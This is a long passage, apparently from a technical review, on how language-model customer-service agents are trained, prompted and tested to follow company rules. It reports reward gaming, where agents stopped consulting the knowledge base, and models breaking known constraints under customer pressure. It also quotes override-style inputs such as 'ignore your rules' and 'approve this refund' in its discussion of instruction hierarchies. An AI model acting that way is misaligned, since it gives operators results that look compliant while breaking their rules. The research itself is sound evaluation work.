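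T-Tech's agent shows what a penalty can achieve in practice. Stoianov and colleagues trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model produces several answers to the same conversation and training makes the above-average ones more likely. (If every answer in the group breaks the rule equally, the penalty gives the model nothing to learn from.) Their reward combined precision, the share of an answer's claims that its evidence supports, with coverage of the verified claims in the employee's reply. They then multiplied it by

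0.4 + 0.6g

where g runs from 0 to 1 and measures compliance with written rules. One rule forbids telling an invited customer what bonus the inviter receives, even though the agent can see the figure. Adding this factor reduced the share of answers that a GPT-5.5 judge flagged for unsupported claims or rule violations from 26.7% to 17.2%. The penalty is soft, however. An otherwise perfect answer that breaks the rules completely keeps a reward of 0.4, more than a compliant answer worth 0.3.

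The team later put more weight on precision and replaced the general factor with ten specific checks drawn from expert reviews. The final model's flagged share was 8.6%, against 13.6% for the same base model trained by imitating GPT-5.5. Human reviewers found a similar difference in live conversations, with critical errors in 0.9% of the final model's and 3.1% of the imitation-trained model's. In a randomised test, the deployed system closed 80.8% of conversations without an employee, compared with 63.3% for the old procedural bot. That test covered the whole system, including a revised knowledge base. The agent could only read records, so the test is not evidence about agents that pay refunds.

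Optimising a reward also produced behaviour that the team didn't want. Early versions almost stopped consulting the knowledge base and answered from memorised patterns, which would be especially harmful after a rule change. The team therefore added a small reward for retrieving the relevant sections. Another version was rewarded for matching the structure and tone of employees' answers. A judge preferred its style in 74.2% of decided comparisons, but it closed only 78.6% of live conversations, compared with 84.4% for the final model.

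Business results alone don't show that an agent follows business rules. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, combined strategies from expert conversations with reinforcement learning at ByteDance. They report 23.67% better issue resolution and 6.6% fewer transfers to staff in live tests, but an agent could improve both figures by granting refunds too freely.

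### Equal scores, different behaviour

Eberhart and McMillan (2021), in *Dialogue Management for Interactive API Search*, tested whether a learned agent with the same score as a hand-written one also behaves in much the same way. Their setting was small, a system that helps programmers find functions in a software library. At each turn, the system can ask for a better query, suggest keywords, recommend one function or list several. One version followed hand-written rules with tuned thresholds. The other treated the dialogue as a POMDP and learned to choose actions using a neural network and a simulated programmer. Both aimed to keep conversations short and limit unnecessary text.

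After about five million training steps, which took 48 hours on the researchers' computer, the learned version scored slightly higher than the hand-written one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The learned version departed from the hand-written rules in 80.1% of the dialogues for one library and 92.3% for the other. For example, in the first library's test, the hand-written rules called for suggesting keywords 201 times, and the learned version did something else every time.

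A learned agent is harder to control because its reward score doesn't determine its behaviour. A developer who knows only that it earns the same reward as the rule-based version can't predict what it will do next. Tests that check for the old rules' actions would fail often, and some of those failures would be harmless.

Still, divergence does not necessarily mean disobedience. A dialogue counts as divergent after one different choice, and about 70% of the individual actions in the first library's test matched. Most disagreements concerned matters of judgement, such as whether to show one function or a list. The learned version almost always agreed with the hand-written rules where the training reward imposed a penalty of 10 for ignoring a direct request. It gave information about a function in all 1,575 cases where the rules called for it. A precise, heavy penalty evidently can produce reliable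 behaviour, at least in the situations that training covers.

A test with four programmers showed a different weakness. The learned version earned a better reward than a plain search tool, but users found the right function in 58% of tasks with it, against 75% with the plain tool. With 24 tasks in all, the difference is about two tasks, but it illustrates how a system can do well on its reward while doing worse at what the reward was meant to represent.

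### Training the written policy into the weights

Recent work starts from the policy document instead of old conversations. In policy internalisation, developers train a model to follow the document so that they can leave it out of the input. The main motive is to avoid processing the document with every question. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, estimate that such documents run from about 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, compared with 50 to 200 for a typical customer's question.

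*Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* tests training methods on artificial policies of adjustable difficulty. The baseline trains an agent to imitate 1,000 to 30,000 worked examples, each with the correct reasoning and tool calls. In the improved method, a language model first sorts the policy's rules by type. For plain facts, it generates paraphrases and questions. For rules of conduct, it writes model answers. For conditions, it invents cases, such as customers with different numbers of bags, and works out the fee for each. The agent trains on all this material before the worked examples.

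The benefit depended on how well the model could read the policy in the first place. On policies with conditions nested three deep, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 1% of tasks with the document in its prompt and in 85% after the full training. The newer Qwen3-32B read the same policies much better, and internalisation slightly lowered its success rate. It also made the model worse at following changes, as these results for Qwen3-32B with 30,000 examples show:

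| Test | Policy in the prompt, no training | Imitation only | With extra policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks under the original policy | 53% | 36% | 47% |
| Tasks after part of the policy changes | 53% | 0% | 25% |
| Tasks after a new policy replaces it | 53% | 0% | 5% |
| Questions about the policy (score out of 100) | 76 | 0 | 13 |
| General instruction following | 44% | 45% | 43% |

In the shop example, the second row corresponds to the change from a 30-day limit to a 14-day one. A model trained on the old limit often fails to apply the new one when a note tells it about the change. More examples made some of this worse; with only 1,000, the model with extra policy training scored 59 on questions about the policy. It seems to have learned solutions to the tasks at the expense of the rules behind them.

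Reinforcement learning may reduce the problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a small model on policies that involve images, first on the policy text, then on worked examples, and finally by trial and error. In the last stage, they included the policy in the prompt for some of the model's attempts so that more of them would comply. On the hardest text-based decision rules, training raised accuracy from 13.2% with the policy in the prompt to 77.8% without it. When the prompt supplied changed rules, the model still reached 59.4%, while a model trained with only the worked examples reached 16.4%. But Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, scored 90.1% with the original policy in its prompt, so a company that can accept the longer prompt may not need the training.

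Context distillation, a related method, can teach a new rule without transcripts of people applying it. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a student model answers without the document, and training moves its word choices towards those of a teacher model that is given the document. The shop could give the teacher the 14-day policy and generate day-20 requests immediately, instead of waiting for employees to refuse real customers. However, the student would also learn any mistakes the teacher made in interpreting the policy.

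In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that putting the document back in the student's prompt substantially reduced accuracy in 8 of 14 set-ups, which covered medical questions, harmful-content classification, games and mathematics. Ordinary distillation trains the student only without the document, so it doesn't constrain how the student behaves when the document is present. Adding a term that penalises differences between the student's answers with and without the document reduced the harm in 12 of the 14 set-ups. A company therefore needs to test a reminder of the rules in the prompt as it would any other change.

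### Retraining and forgetting

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so training it to handle refunds can make it worse at handling exchanges or at general reasoning. This is called catastrophic forgetting. The table above shows no loss in general instruction following, but Wang, Liu and colleagues found marked losses in general reasoning after plain fine-tuning on a small set of tool-use examples. Their three-stage method largely avoided these losses.

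The training method affects how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that had learned a new task equally well and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training used for imitation. Forgetting depended on how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the original ones. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning mainly to training on the model's own outputs, which already fit its probabilities. Training on transcripts written by employees can change those probabilities much more.

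Even with less forgetting, an update still takes work and money. After the shop changes its refund window, developers must prepare new examples, run the training, and retest exchanges, cancellations and identity checks as well as refunds. The experiments with 32-billion-parameter models used eight H100 processors, which are expensive chips built for AI work, and the worked examples may cost more than the computing.

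Some researchers are trying to replace the training run with a single calculation. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), a second network reads a document and produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to the main model or remove. *Internalizer* (2026) extends the idea to a model with 284 billion parameters and documents of up to 4,096 tokens. With the adapter, the model predicted the next token of an unseen document correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points better than without it. The test measured recall and supplied the correct preceding text at each step. The model still got about one token in seven wrong, which in a refund policy could include the number of days allowed.

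T-Tech instead kept its rules outside the model's weights, in 12 files that editors can change. It trained the model to search and use these files during each conversation. Stoianov and colleagues ran their controlled test for eight days and monitored the agent for about five more weeks. They consider this period too short to establish how well the agent handles rule changes.

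## Company rules given to a language model in its prompt

The simplest way to keep company rules outside a model's weights is to put them in its prompt, and this is now a common way to build a customer-service agent. A developer takes a general model from a provider such as OpenAI or Google and writes the company policy into the system prompt, a block of text that the model receives ahead of the conversation. The shop's could read:

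> Confirm the customer's identity before you discuss an order. You may refund up to $50 if the order arrived in the last 30 days. Pass larger refunds to an employee.

Each time the customer writes, the software sends the model the company's policy, descriptions of the available tools and the whole conversation so far. The model then replies or calls a tool. If it calls a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. The model's weights don't change during the conversation, so it has to apply the policy anew at every step.

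The rules are hand-written, but the model's ability to apply them is learned. If a company shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14, it can edit the prompt, and the new rule applies from the next conversation without retraining. But the prompt only makes the model more likely to refuse a refund requested on day 20. If the model calls the refund tool anyway, the customer gets the money unless other software stops the payment.

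It's also hard to tell how much the written rules affect a model's behaviour. Yao and colleagues deleted the shop policy from GPT-4o's input and found that the model could still do most of its job using common sense. A model may therefore seem to obey an ordinary rule when it would have behaved the same way without it. The text is essential for unusual rules, such as a ban on refunds for gift wrapping, because common sense wouldn't lead the model to follow them.

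### Ranking the company above the customer

The system prompt and the customer's messages reach the model as one sequence of text, with markers that indicate the source of each part. Learning to predict the next word doesn't teach a model that one source outranks another, so providers add training for an instruction hierarchy, a fixed order of priority. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for this training, ranks the sources from highest to lowest as system, developer, user and tool. The company writes at one of the top two levels, and the customer is the user. The tool level covers text returned by software, such as a product review containing the words "approve this refund". The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, it may agree to a customer's request to answer in French, but not to a request to extend the company's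 return window to 60 days.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes how Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow lower-ranked requests that are compatible with higher-ranked instructions and ignore those that conflict. The paper's own method starts with two text-processing instructions that a model can't obey together. One goes in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and a program writes the correct response to each. The two responses form a preference pair, with the response to the system prompt preferred and the other rejected. Swapping the two instructions gives a second pair, so the model can't do well by always favouring the same instruction.

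Other teams use reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used a language model to rewrite half of the user prompts so that they conflicted with the system prompts, and rewarded the model in training for working out which instruction took priority. *IH-Challenge* pairs difficult attacks with high-priority instructions simple enough for a short Python program to check, so the reward doesn't depend on another model's judgment.

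Writing "company rules come first" in the prompt is a poor substitute for training the model to rank instructions by source. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, IHEval, on which performance dropped sharply when instructions conflicted and stating the order of priority helped little. A company that rents a model therefore depends largely on the ranking its provider has trained into it. That ranking only helps when instructions from different sources conflict, so the model can still overlook or misapply a rule that no other instruction contradicts.

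### Many rules at once

In the best-known test of how many instructions a model can handle, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing a list of required words and counted how many appeared. With 500 words on the list, the best models included 68%. Models also tended to favour words near the start of the list. According to Kutomanov's review of this work, *Instruction Capacity* (2026), that bias peaked when the list had 150 to 200 words and faded with the longest lists, where models dropped words from throughout.

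Those scores are out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a repeat of the test in May 2026, in which newer models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words when given 5,000, though its score dipped once, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave out words at about 750. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, concludes that prompts can now be extremely detailed.

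That conclusion needs care, because 99% of 5,000 words still leaves 50 missing, and if these were rules in a company policy, one of the 50 could be the identity check. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) measured how often five models followed every rule they were given when writing short essays. Each essay had 10 to 160 rules about required and forbidden words, length, paragraphs, and the opening and closing text. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all the rules in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80, where the other four models were also at or near zero. Setting the rules out as a list, a table or prose made no consistent difference. Moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models and hurt two others.

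The collapse is mostly arithmetic. If a model follows each rule with probability p, and its failures are independent, it follows all k rules with probability

P(all k rules) = p^k

At 99% per rule, 20 rules give 82%. At 95% they give 36%. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on one to twelve rules and found that failures were indeed almost independent. The success rate for a single rule also fell slowly as the number of rules rose, roughly as

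average success per rule = 72% × 0.922^(k − 1)

With eight rules, the models followed any given rule about 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded less than half the time once there were seven rules. Having the model plan before writing didn't help, and when it could correct itself or make five attempts, the drop came only one or two rules later.

Claude Sonnet 5 did far better with ten of Eliav's rules than GPT-5.5 did with seven of Vasileva's, so the number of rules can't fully explain the difference. Some of Vasileva's rules are clearly harder, such as writing an essay without a certain letter. Neither test is much like a refund policy, because every rule applied to the same piece of text, whereas a shop's policy might have 50 rules, of which five apply to a given conversation. Vasileva found that adding rules hurt performance most where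 the model had to keep track of something throughout its answer, and little where the rule called for a yes-or-no decision. A $50 limit is like a yes-or-no decision, while having to get the customer's consent before every change to an order is closer to keeping track of something throughout.

### Long conversations

Customers rarely explain everything in their first message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects models. They split complete instructions for tasks such as programming and database queries into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, average performance fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the split version. The models' best runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs grew much wider. Models often guessed at missing details,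 proposed an answer too early and then stuck to it. An agent might do the same when a customer asks to return a jacket and mentions three messages later that it came from the clearance rail.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to lost ability, and reports a method that removes much of the drop. Whatever its cause, the effect has persisted beyond the 2025 models. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports losses of up to roughly 30% of single-turn accuracy when users changed their requests mid-conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also found the effect in systems that look up documents, although at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

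In these experiments the task arrived in pieces, whereas company policy is there from the start and the concern is whether the agent still follows it much later. In *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), users stated rules of style and format and then continued the conversation for 50 turns. Average accuracy on a single rule fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules given at the start and by 63% when the user added them one at a time. Replacing an old rule with a new one brought accuracy back to its initial level, but it then declined faster than before. Ten of the eleven models were open-weight, and several were small. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single rule.

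The effect may not exist in shorter conversations. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the length from four to ten turns and found no detectable difference, and models broke early instructions no more often than recent ones. The number of instructions did matter. With three instructions, most models succeeded only about a third as often as with one, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied everything in 48.4% of tasks. Customer service conversations may fall between these two experiments in length, since those in τ-bench average about 29 turns by the count in *Beyond IVR*.

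Repeating the rules is a simple precaution. Kutomanov describes an experiment with 2024 models in which restating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share the models met by 22.3 percentage points. The shop's software could insert the refund rules again whenever the customer mentions a refund.

Recent models also differ in how much long contexts affect them. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured how far a model's manner shifts during long coding sessions. A September 2026 extension found a strong shift in Claude Opus 5, a smaller one in Claude Fable 5.1 and almost none in GPT-6. Although a change of manner is different from breaking a refund rule, these differences are a reason to repeat long-conversation tests whenever the company changes models.

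### Exceptions and conflicting rules

In the earlier example of a loyalty member returning a clearance item on day 45, hand-written code at least gives the same answer every time. A model given the rules "members have 60 days" and "clearance goods are not refundable" has to choose which one applies, and may choose differently for the next member.

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, argue that conflict between instructions is an important reason why adherence falls as a prompt grows, since each new instruction can clash with earlier ones. The IBM researchers built a tool that scores the conflict in a set of instructions, so a developer can see the likely effect of a new rule before customers are exposed to it. They also tried improving the model's replies after it had written them, which raised the rate of instruction following by up to 7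 points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten. A developer therefore probably gains more by removing the conflict.

Rules can be hard to apply even when they don't contradict each other. Kutomanov's review includes AgentIF, a 2025 test based on the prompts of real agent applications, which contain many conditions of the form "if this, then that". The best model followed fewer than 30% of these prompts completely. Complex combinations of conditions were among the hardest parts to follow, as were instructions about using tools.

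### Insistent customers

Hierarchy training covers explicit conflicts, such as a customer writing "ignore your rules", but a customer who simply keeps insisting creates a less explicit one. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) describes an experiment in which models developed ideas over several turns under fixed constraints, with either neutral or pressing prompts. Under pressure, Gemini Flash-Lite was breaking constraints it could still recite. This happened in 42% of runs after the first turn, 79% after the second and 87% after the fifth. GPT-5.4's rate never exceeded about 21%. The task was not customer service, but the results show why asking an agent to state the refund limit is a weak test of whether it will keep to it.

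Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, built 2,500 scenarios from public complaints to airlines, hotels, shops and other businesses. The simulated customer knows the full story and reveals it gradually, depending on how the agent responds. Agents often offered compensation before they understood what had gone wrong. They did substantially better when they were given all the information at the start, which suggests that weak questioning is a large part of the problem.

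A written procedure in the prompt raised GPT-5's average score for fair treatment from 3.45 to 3.92 on a five-point scale. Adding case-based guidance to the same procedure lowered the score to 3.58. The procedure barely changed GPT-5's average compensation offer, which went from $53.80 to $52.58. A company that wants to limit compensation should probably state an explicit limit and test that separately.

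### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Fixed lists of questions can't test most of this, because what the customer says next depends on what the agent has just done. τ-bench (Yao et al.) therefore simulates a customer with a private script containing an identity, a request and some preferences. For instance, the customer might want to exchange a keyboard but accept a refund if the right model is out of stock. The agent can't see the script, so it has to ask the customer for these details. It has the company policy in its prompt and can use tools to read and change a database of orders or bookings.

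The designers wrote each of the 165 tasks so that the script and the policy together allow only one correct final state of the database. The grading program checks only the final records and the required information, so two runs can take different routes and both pass, even if one skips a confirmation.

In τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the simulated customer has tools too. The new telecom tasks include faults on the customer's own phone, which the agent can't operate directly, so it has to talk the customer through steps such as checking a setting or restarting the device. An agent may therefore know the right procedure and still fail because its directions are unclear or come in the wrong order.

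On the original shop tasks, the success rate rose from GPT-4o's 61% to GPT-5's 79%, and both are now old models.

### Benchmarks that check the process

Three benchmarks from 2026 look at the steps as well as the result. The one in *Beyond IVR*, called JourneyBench, consists of 703 conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms. A language model drafted ten procedures as graphs, and five contact-centre employees checked each one. Four won unanimous approval, of which the benchmark uses three. Software then traced every route through each graph and produced versions in which a tool fails or the customer lacks a piece of information. The score for a conversation is

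correct parameter values ÷ expected parameter values

provided that the agent made exactly the expected tool calls in the expected order. One missing, extra or misplaced call reduces the score to zero.

With the whole procedure in a single prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.564 on average. When an outside program tracked the procedure and showed the model only the current step, the score rose to 0.717. Both set-ups scored about 0.87 when nothing went wrong. The single prompt did worse when a tool failed (0.511 against 0.857) or information was missing (0.309 against 0.530), because the agent often carried on when it should have stopped. Some errors were unrelated to the rules. For example, one agent submitted a credit score of 700, which was the example in a tool's description, although the customer had said 720. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help. The benchmark also checks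 only tool calls, so what an agent promises a customer does not affect its score.

In *SAGE*, Shi, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between an agent misreading the customer and misapplying the rules. With each reply, the agent must state how it classifies the case, which path it is following through the procedure and which action it chooses. Three judge models vote on the correct classification, and a program uses the result to look up the correct path and action in a graph of the procedure. The overall score is weighted 80% for following the procedure and 20% for conversation quality.

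Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of 27 models tested on six kinds of service, with 72.6 out of 100. Agents earn partial credit, so the score is not the percentage of compliant conversations. In the more complicated services, such as refunds for online purchases and flights, models often classified the case correctly but chose the wrong action. Most scores peaked around the fifth turn and were lower by the fifteenth. When customers became hostile, models followed the procedure less well but stayed just as polite, so a supervisor who checks transcripts only for tone would miss the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 has since had several successors, so its score shows what models could do at the time.

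*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding of the three, has 120 tasks involving regulated services in banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. It turns legal requirements into 53 "rule cards", each of which states when a duty applies, what the agent must do and what evidence in the transcript would show that the agent did it. In one banking task, a customer reports a payment error by phone to a bank that insists on written confirmation. US rules then require the bank to tell the customer that written confirmation is needed and give the address to send it to. An agent that files the dispute correctly but leaves this out gets the right result without following the required process.

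A program checks the order of steps and whether the agent had permission for them, while a judge model checks what it told the customer. These were the results:

| Model | Right result | Right result and compliant process |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% |
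| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |
| All runs | 69.3% | 13.8% |

Four out of five runs with the right result broke at least one process rule. In banking, agents reached the right result 94% of the time, but only 6% of the time did they also follow every process rule. Most of the violations were in the conversation. Of the 466 runs that passed on result but failed on process, the judge model alone rejected 329 and the program alone rejected 38. A company that audits only its agent's database changes would have missed the violations in all 329.

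The gap is partly due to strict grading, since one failed item, however minor, fails the whole run. Software engineers reviewed the rule cards, and Yu and colleagues say that a failed check doesn't establish a breach of the law. The table also omits the strongest models available in October 2026. Yu and colleagues used one of these, GPT-6 Astra, as an alternative judge but not as an agent. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-4o mini, which suggests that newer models do better, but GPT-5.4 still failed nearly four times in five.

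### What simulated customers and machine judges can show

Pass^k requires repeating the same request many times, which is practical with simulated customers but not with real ones. Simulated customers can also distort the results. In *Beyond IVR*, some invented details that were not in their scripts or ended the conversation too soon, and the agent lost points for it. Laban and colleagues inspected several hundred of their own conversations and found errors by the simulator or the grading software in fewer than 5%. These errors put the tested model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of the conversations. They worry more that their simulated users were too easy to deal with. Each one eventually supplied everything the model needed and rarely strayed from the subject, so performance probably drops more in real conversations.

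*Beyond IVR* scores its simulated conversations on the quality checklist that clients use for live calls. They scored 84%, similar to real conversations. But a model filled in the checklist, which covers matters such as empathy, clarity and whether the agent resolved the request. A similar score doesn't establish that real customers ask for the same things, or try the same tricks, as simulated ones. For example, a script written to test the refund limit is unlikely to include a fraud that its author hasn't thought of.

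Machine judges can be badly wrong about whether answers follow a long list of rules. Kutomanov cites a test with ten instructions in which a judge model found full compliance in 66% of answers, while a program found it in 21%. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but left the ranking of models almost unchanged. Scores from different judges are therefore a poor basis for comparison, but scores from a single judge usually show which of two prompts works better.

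To check CXBench's judge, an expert reviewed 120 transcripts. The published rates imply that the judge passed 33 on process and the expert passed 27, including 23 that both passed. The judge was slightly more lenient overall, so harsh judging is unlikely to explain the gap between results and compliance. But ten of its 33 passes were wrong, so a company could not rely on it to certify individual conversations. The team had also used these transcripts to refine the judge, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

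Even with a perfect judge, a benchmark score wouldn't predict how often an agent follows the rules in live use, because benchmarks contain a far larger share of hard cases than a normal working day. Suppose the shop's agent follows the rules in 99% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones. Its score on a benchmark with equal numbers of each would be about 75%. If only one in ten real requests is hard, it follows the rules in about 94% of them overall. The shop can find out what share of its own requests are hard only by having people read a random sample of its conversations.

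## Updating rules through retrieval, and how retrieval fails

A shop's refund policy fits in a prompt, but a bank may have hundreds of documents on fees, disputes and lost cards. Sending all of them to the model with every message is slow and expensive, and can make the model less accurate. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead keeps the documents in a searchable store, looks for passages relevant to the customer's question, and adds only those to the model's input.

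The rules remain ordinary text, which editors can change without touching code or retraining a model. But the agent can follow only the rules that the search finds. The store may also contain old versions, rules for other countries and careless summaries.

### From document to answer

Software first splits the documents into chunks, usually of a few hundred words. Splitting at a fixed length can separate a rule from its exception, so that "refunds within 30 days" ends up in one chunk and "except clearance goods" in the next. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for Chinese government rules that splits each document by article instead, so that no chunk mixes articles with different start dates.

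An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a customer writes, the software converts the question in the same way and compares its vector, q, with the vector of each chunk, d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The cosine similarity between two text vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have little in common. The software inserts the highest-scoring chunks, often about ten, into the prompt. The model reads them along with the conversation and then replies or calls a tool. An older search method, BM25, scores chunks by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Many systems combine BM25 with vector search.

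Simple systems search once per message. Many newer agents use search as a tool, so the model writes the queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Companies can also reorganise the stored rules. Meituan breaks its rules into short knowledge units and retrieves them by scenario.

### Changing 30 days to 14

Suppose the shop shortens its refund window to 14 days for orders delivered on or after 1 March. An editor changes the returns policy, and the indexing software splits the new text, computes its vectors and deletes the old ones. The next search can then find the 14-day rule. If the software adds the new vectors without deleting the old ones, a search may return either version. Conversations already under way may still contain the old passage from an earlier search.

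Updating the copies takes longer, because the 30-day limit probably also appears on a help page, in the employee handbook, in an email template and in an article about gifts that mentions it in passing. A search for "30 days" will miss copies that say "a month". Someone has to correct or withdraw every copy, and check whether the refund software has its own limit.

But the shop can't delete the old rule altogether, because it still applies to an order that arrived on 20 February. The shop needs to keep one authoritative copy with an end date.

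Here is how the update compares with the other ways of storing the rule:

| Where the rule is | What has to change | When the new rule takes effect | What people tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A passage of text | Next conversation | Another passage with the old limit |
| Hand-written flow | A number in the code | After testing and release | A reply template with the old limit |
| Document store | The document, its index entries and all copies | Next search after re-indexing | An old copy that ranks above the new rule |
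| Model weights | The training examples, then the weights | After retraining and retesting | Old examples left in the training data |

Updating a short policy through retrieval is no faster than editing the prompt. Retrieval's advantage over prompt editing grows with the number of documents, and it is much faster than retraining at any size. But the update is complete only after re-indexing, which may take minutes, and finding old copies, which may take days.

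### Stored answers for familiar questions

A company can avoid some searches by storing approved answers to its most common questions. Pattnayak, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid AI for Responsive Multi-Turn Online Conversations*, combined such answers with RAG for Oracle's cloud customers. A classifier compares each message and the recent conversation with a list of known questions and produces a confidence score. If the score is above 0.85, the customer gets the stored answer. If it is 0.5 or below, the question goes to RAG. For scores in between, the system produces both answers and a language model merges them.

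They tested the design on 10,000 questions, of which 40% had a stored answer:

| System | Accuracy | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers only | 53% | 68 ms |
| RAG only | 91% | 380 ms |
| Both | 95% | 180 ms |

These accuracy figures are weak evidence about adherence. A generated answer counted as correct if it was 90% similar to a reference answer, so an answer with "30 days" instead of "14 days" could easily pass. In a separate check, three people familiar with Oracle's customer support found errors in 32 of 500 conversations and attributed a quarter of those errors to incomplete or outdated retrieval.

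The system also adjusts its threshold, τ, after every 100 interactions:

new τ = τ + λ(N − P)

N is the share of interactions with negative ratings, P is the share with positive ratings, and λ sets the step size. More negative ratings therefore send more questions to RAG. This makes sense for a vague answer about cloud pricing, Pattnayak and colleagues' example, but less sense for refunds, where customers may give a correct refusal a thumbs-down and so steer later customers away from the company's approved wording. When a rule changes, the company must also update any stored answers based on it.

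### The search misses the rule

Retrieval by cosine similarity can miss the text that settles a question, because it ranks texts by how closely they resemble the question. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives an example from software security. A search about a known flaw finds the original warning, which describes the flaw in detail and lists no fix. The later release note lists the fix, but its wording ("fixed in version 4.17.12") is so unlike the question that it ranks 420th of 2,300 documents. The system therefore outputs that no fix exists. A search about refunds could likewise miss a shop notice reading "the period in section 4 is now two weeks", because the notice contains neither "refund" nor "return".

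Retrieval can also fail by returning documents that merely resemble the right one. In an example from *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), the model Kimi was asked about a product code that a Bangladeshi customs order had replaced in 2015. The search returned other customs orders with similar numbers but not the one that made the change, and Kimi reported that it could find no replacement. It answered correctly when given the right order. Failing to find a rule is therefore poor evidence that none exists, and an agent that assumes otherwise will mishandle requests that a rule covers.

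Retrieval also depends on which model writes the query. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, gave different models the same search engine and measured the share of necessary documents each one found. Claude Opus 4.5 found 57%, while GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off found 28%. Changing the model may therefore make a company's search better or worse, even if the documents stay the same.

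### Some of the rules, but not all

*τ-Knowledge*, from the same team, extends τ-bench to a fictional bank with 698 documents and 97 tasks. A task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead. The documents also contain the names of 51 tools that the agent can't use until it has read about them.

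In March 2026, GPT-5.2 had the best result, completing 25.5% of tasks at the first attempt when given a command line to search the files. The best pass^4 was 13.4%. Without any documents, the models averaged about 2%, roughly the share of tasks that only test whether an agent avoids inventing an answer.

Models have improved a good deal since. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in a later update, *τ-knowledge*, that GPT-5.5 scores 37.4%, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. In the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Artificial Analysis' independent run of the same bank tasks, Qwen3.8 Max scores highest at 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The set-ups may differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the best agents in the independent run still fail about half the tasks.

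When a task needs many documents, small search errors compound, as they do when an agent must follow many rules at once. If the search finds each necessary document 95% of the time, and misses are independent, the chance of finding all 18.6 is 0.95^18.6, or about 39%. Finding the complete set 90% of the time would require finding each document 99.4% of the time.

Real misses are not independent. At Claude Opus 4.5's 57%, the same calculation gives about 3 chances in 100,000, yet the agent passed 18.3% of tasks with that search engine. Tasks vary in how many documents they need, one good query can find several related documents at once, and an agent can sometimes guess what a missing document contains. The calculation is still a useful warning for a company that measures its search by the share of documents found. Even if the search finds 95% of them, the agent will pay refunds that it should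 refuse if the missing 5% contains the exception for clearance goods.

Putting all 698 documents in the prompt removes the need to search, and at about 195,000 tokens they fit in the input of several models. But GPT-5.2 succeeded in about 12% of tasks this way, compared with 25.5% when it searched for documents and 32.7% when it received exactly the ones it needed. The irrelevant documents evidently hurt its performance. The models tested were from late 2025, and newer ones may handle long inputs better.

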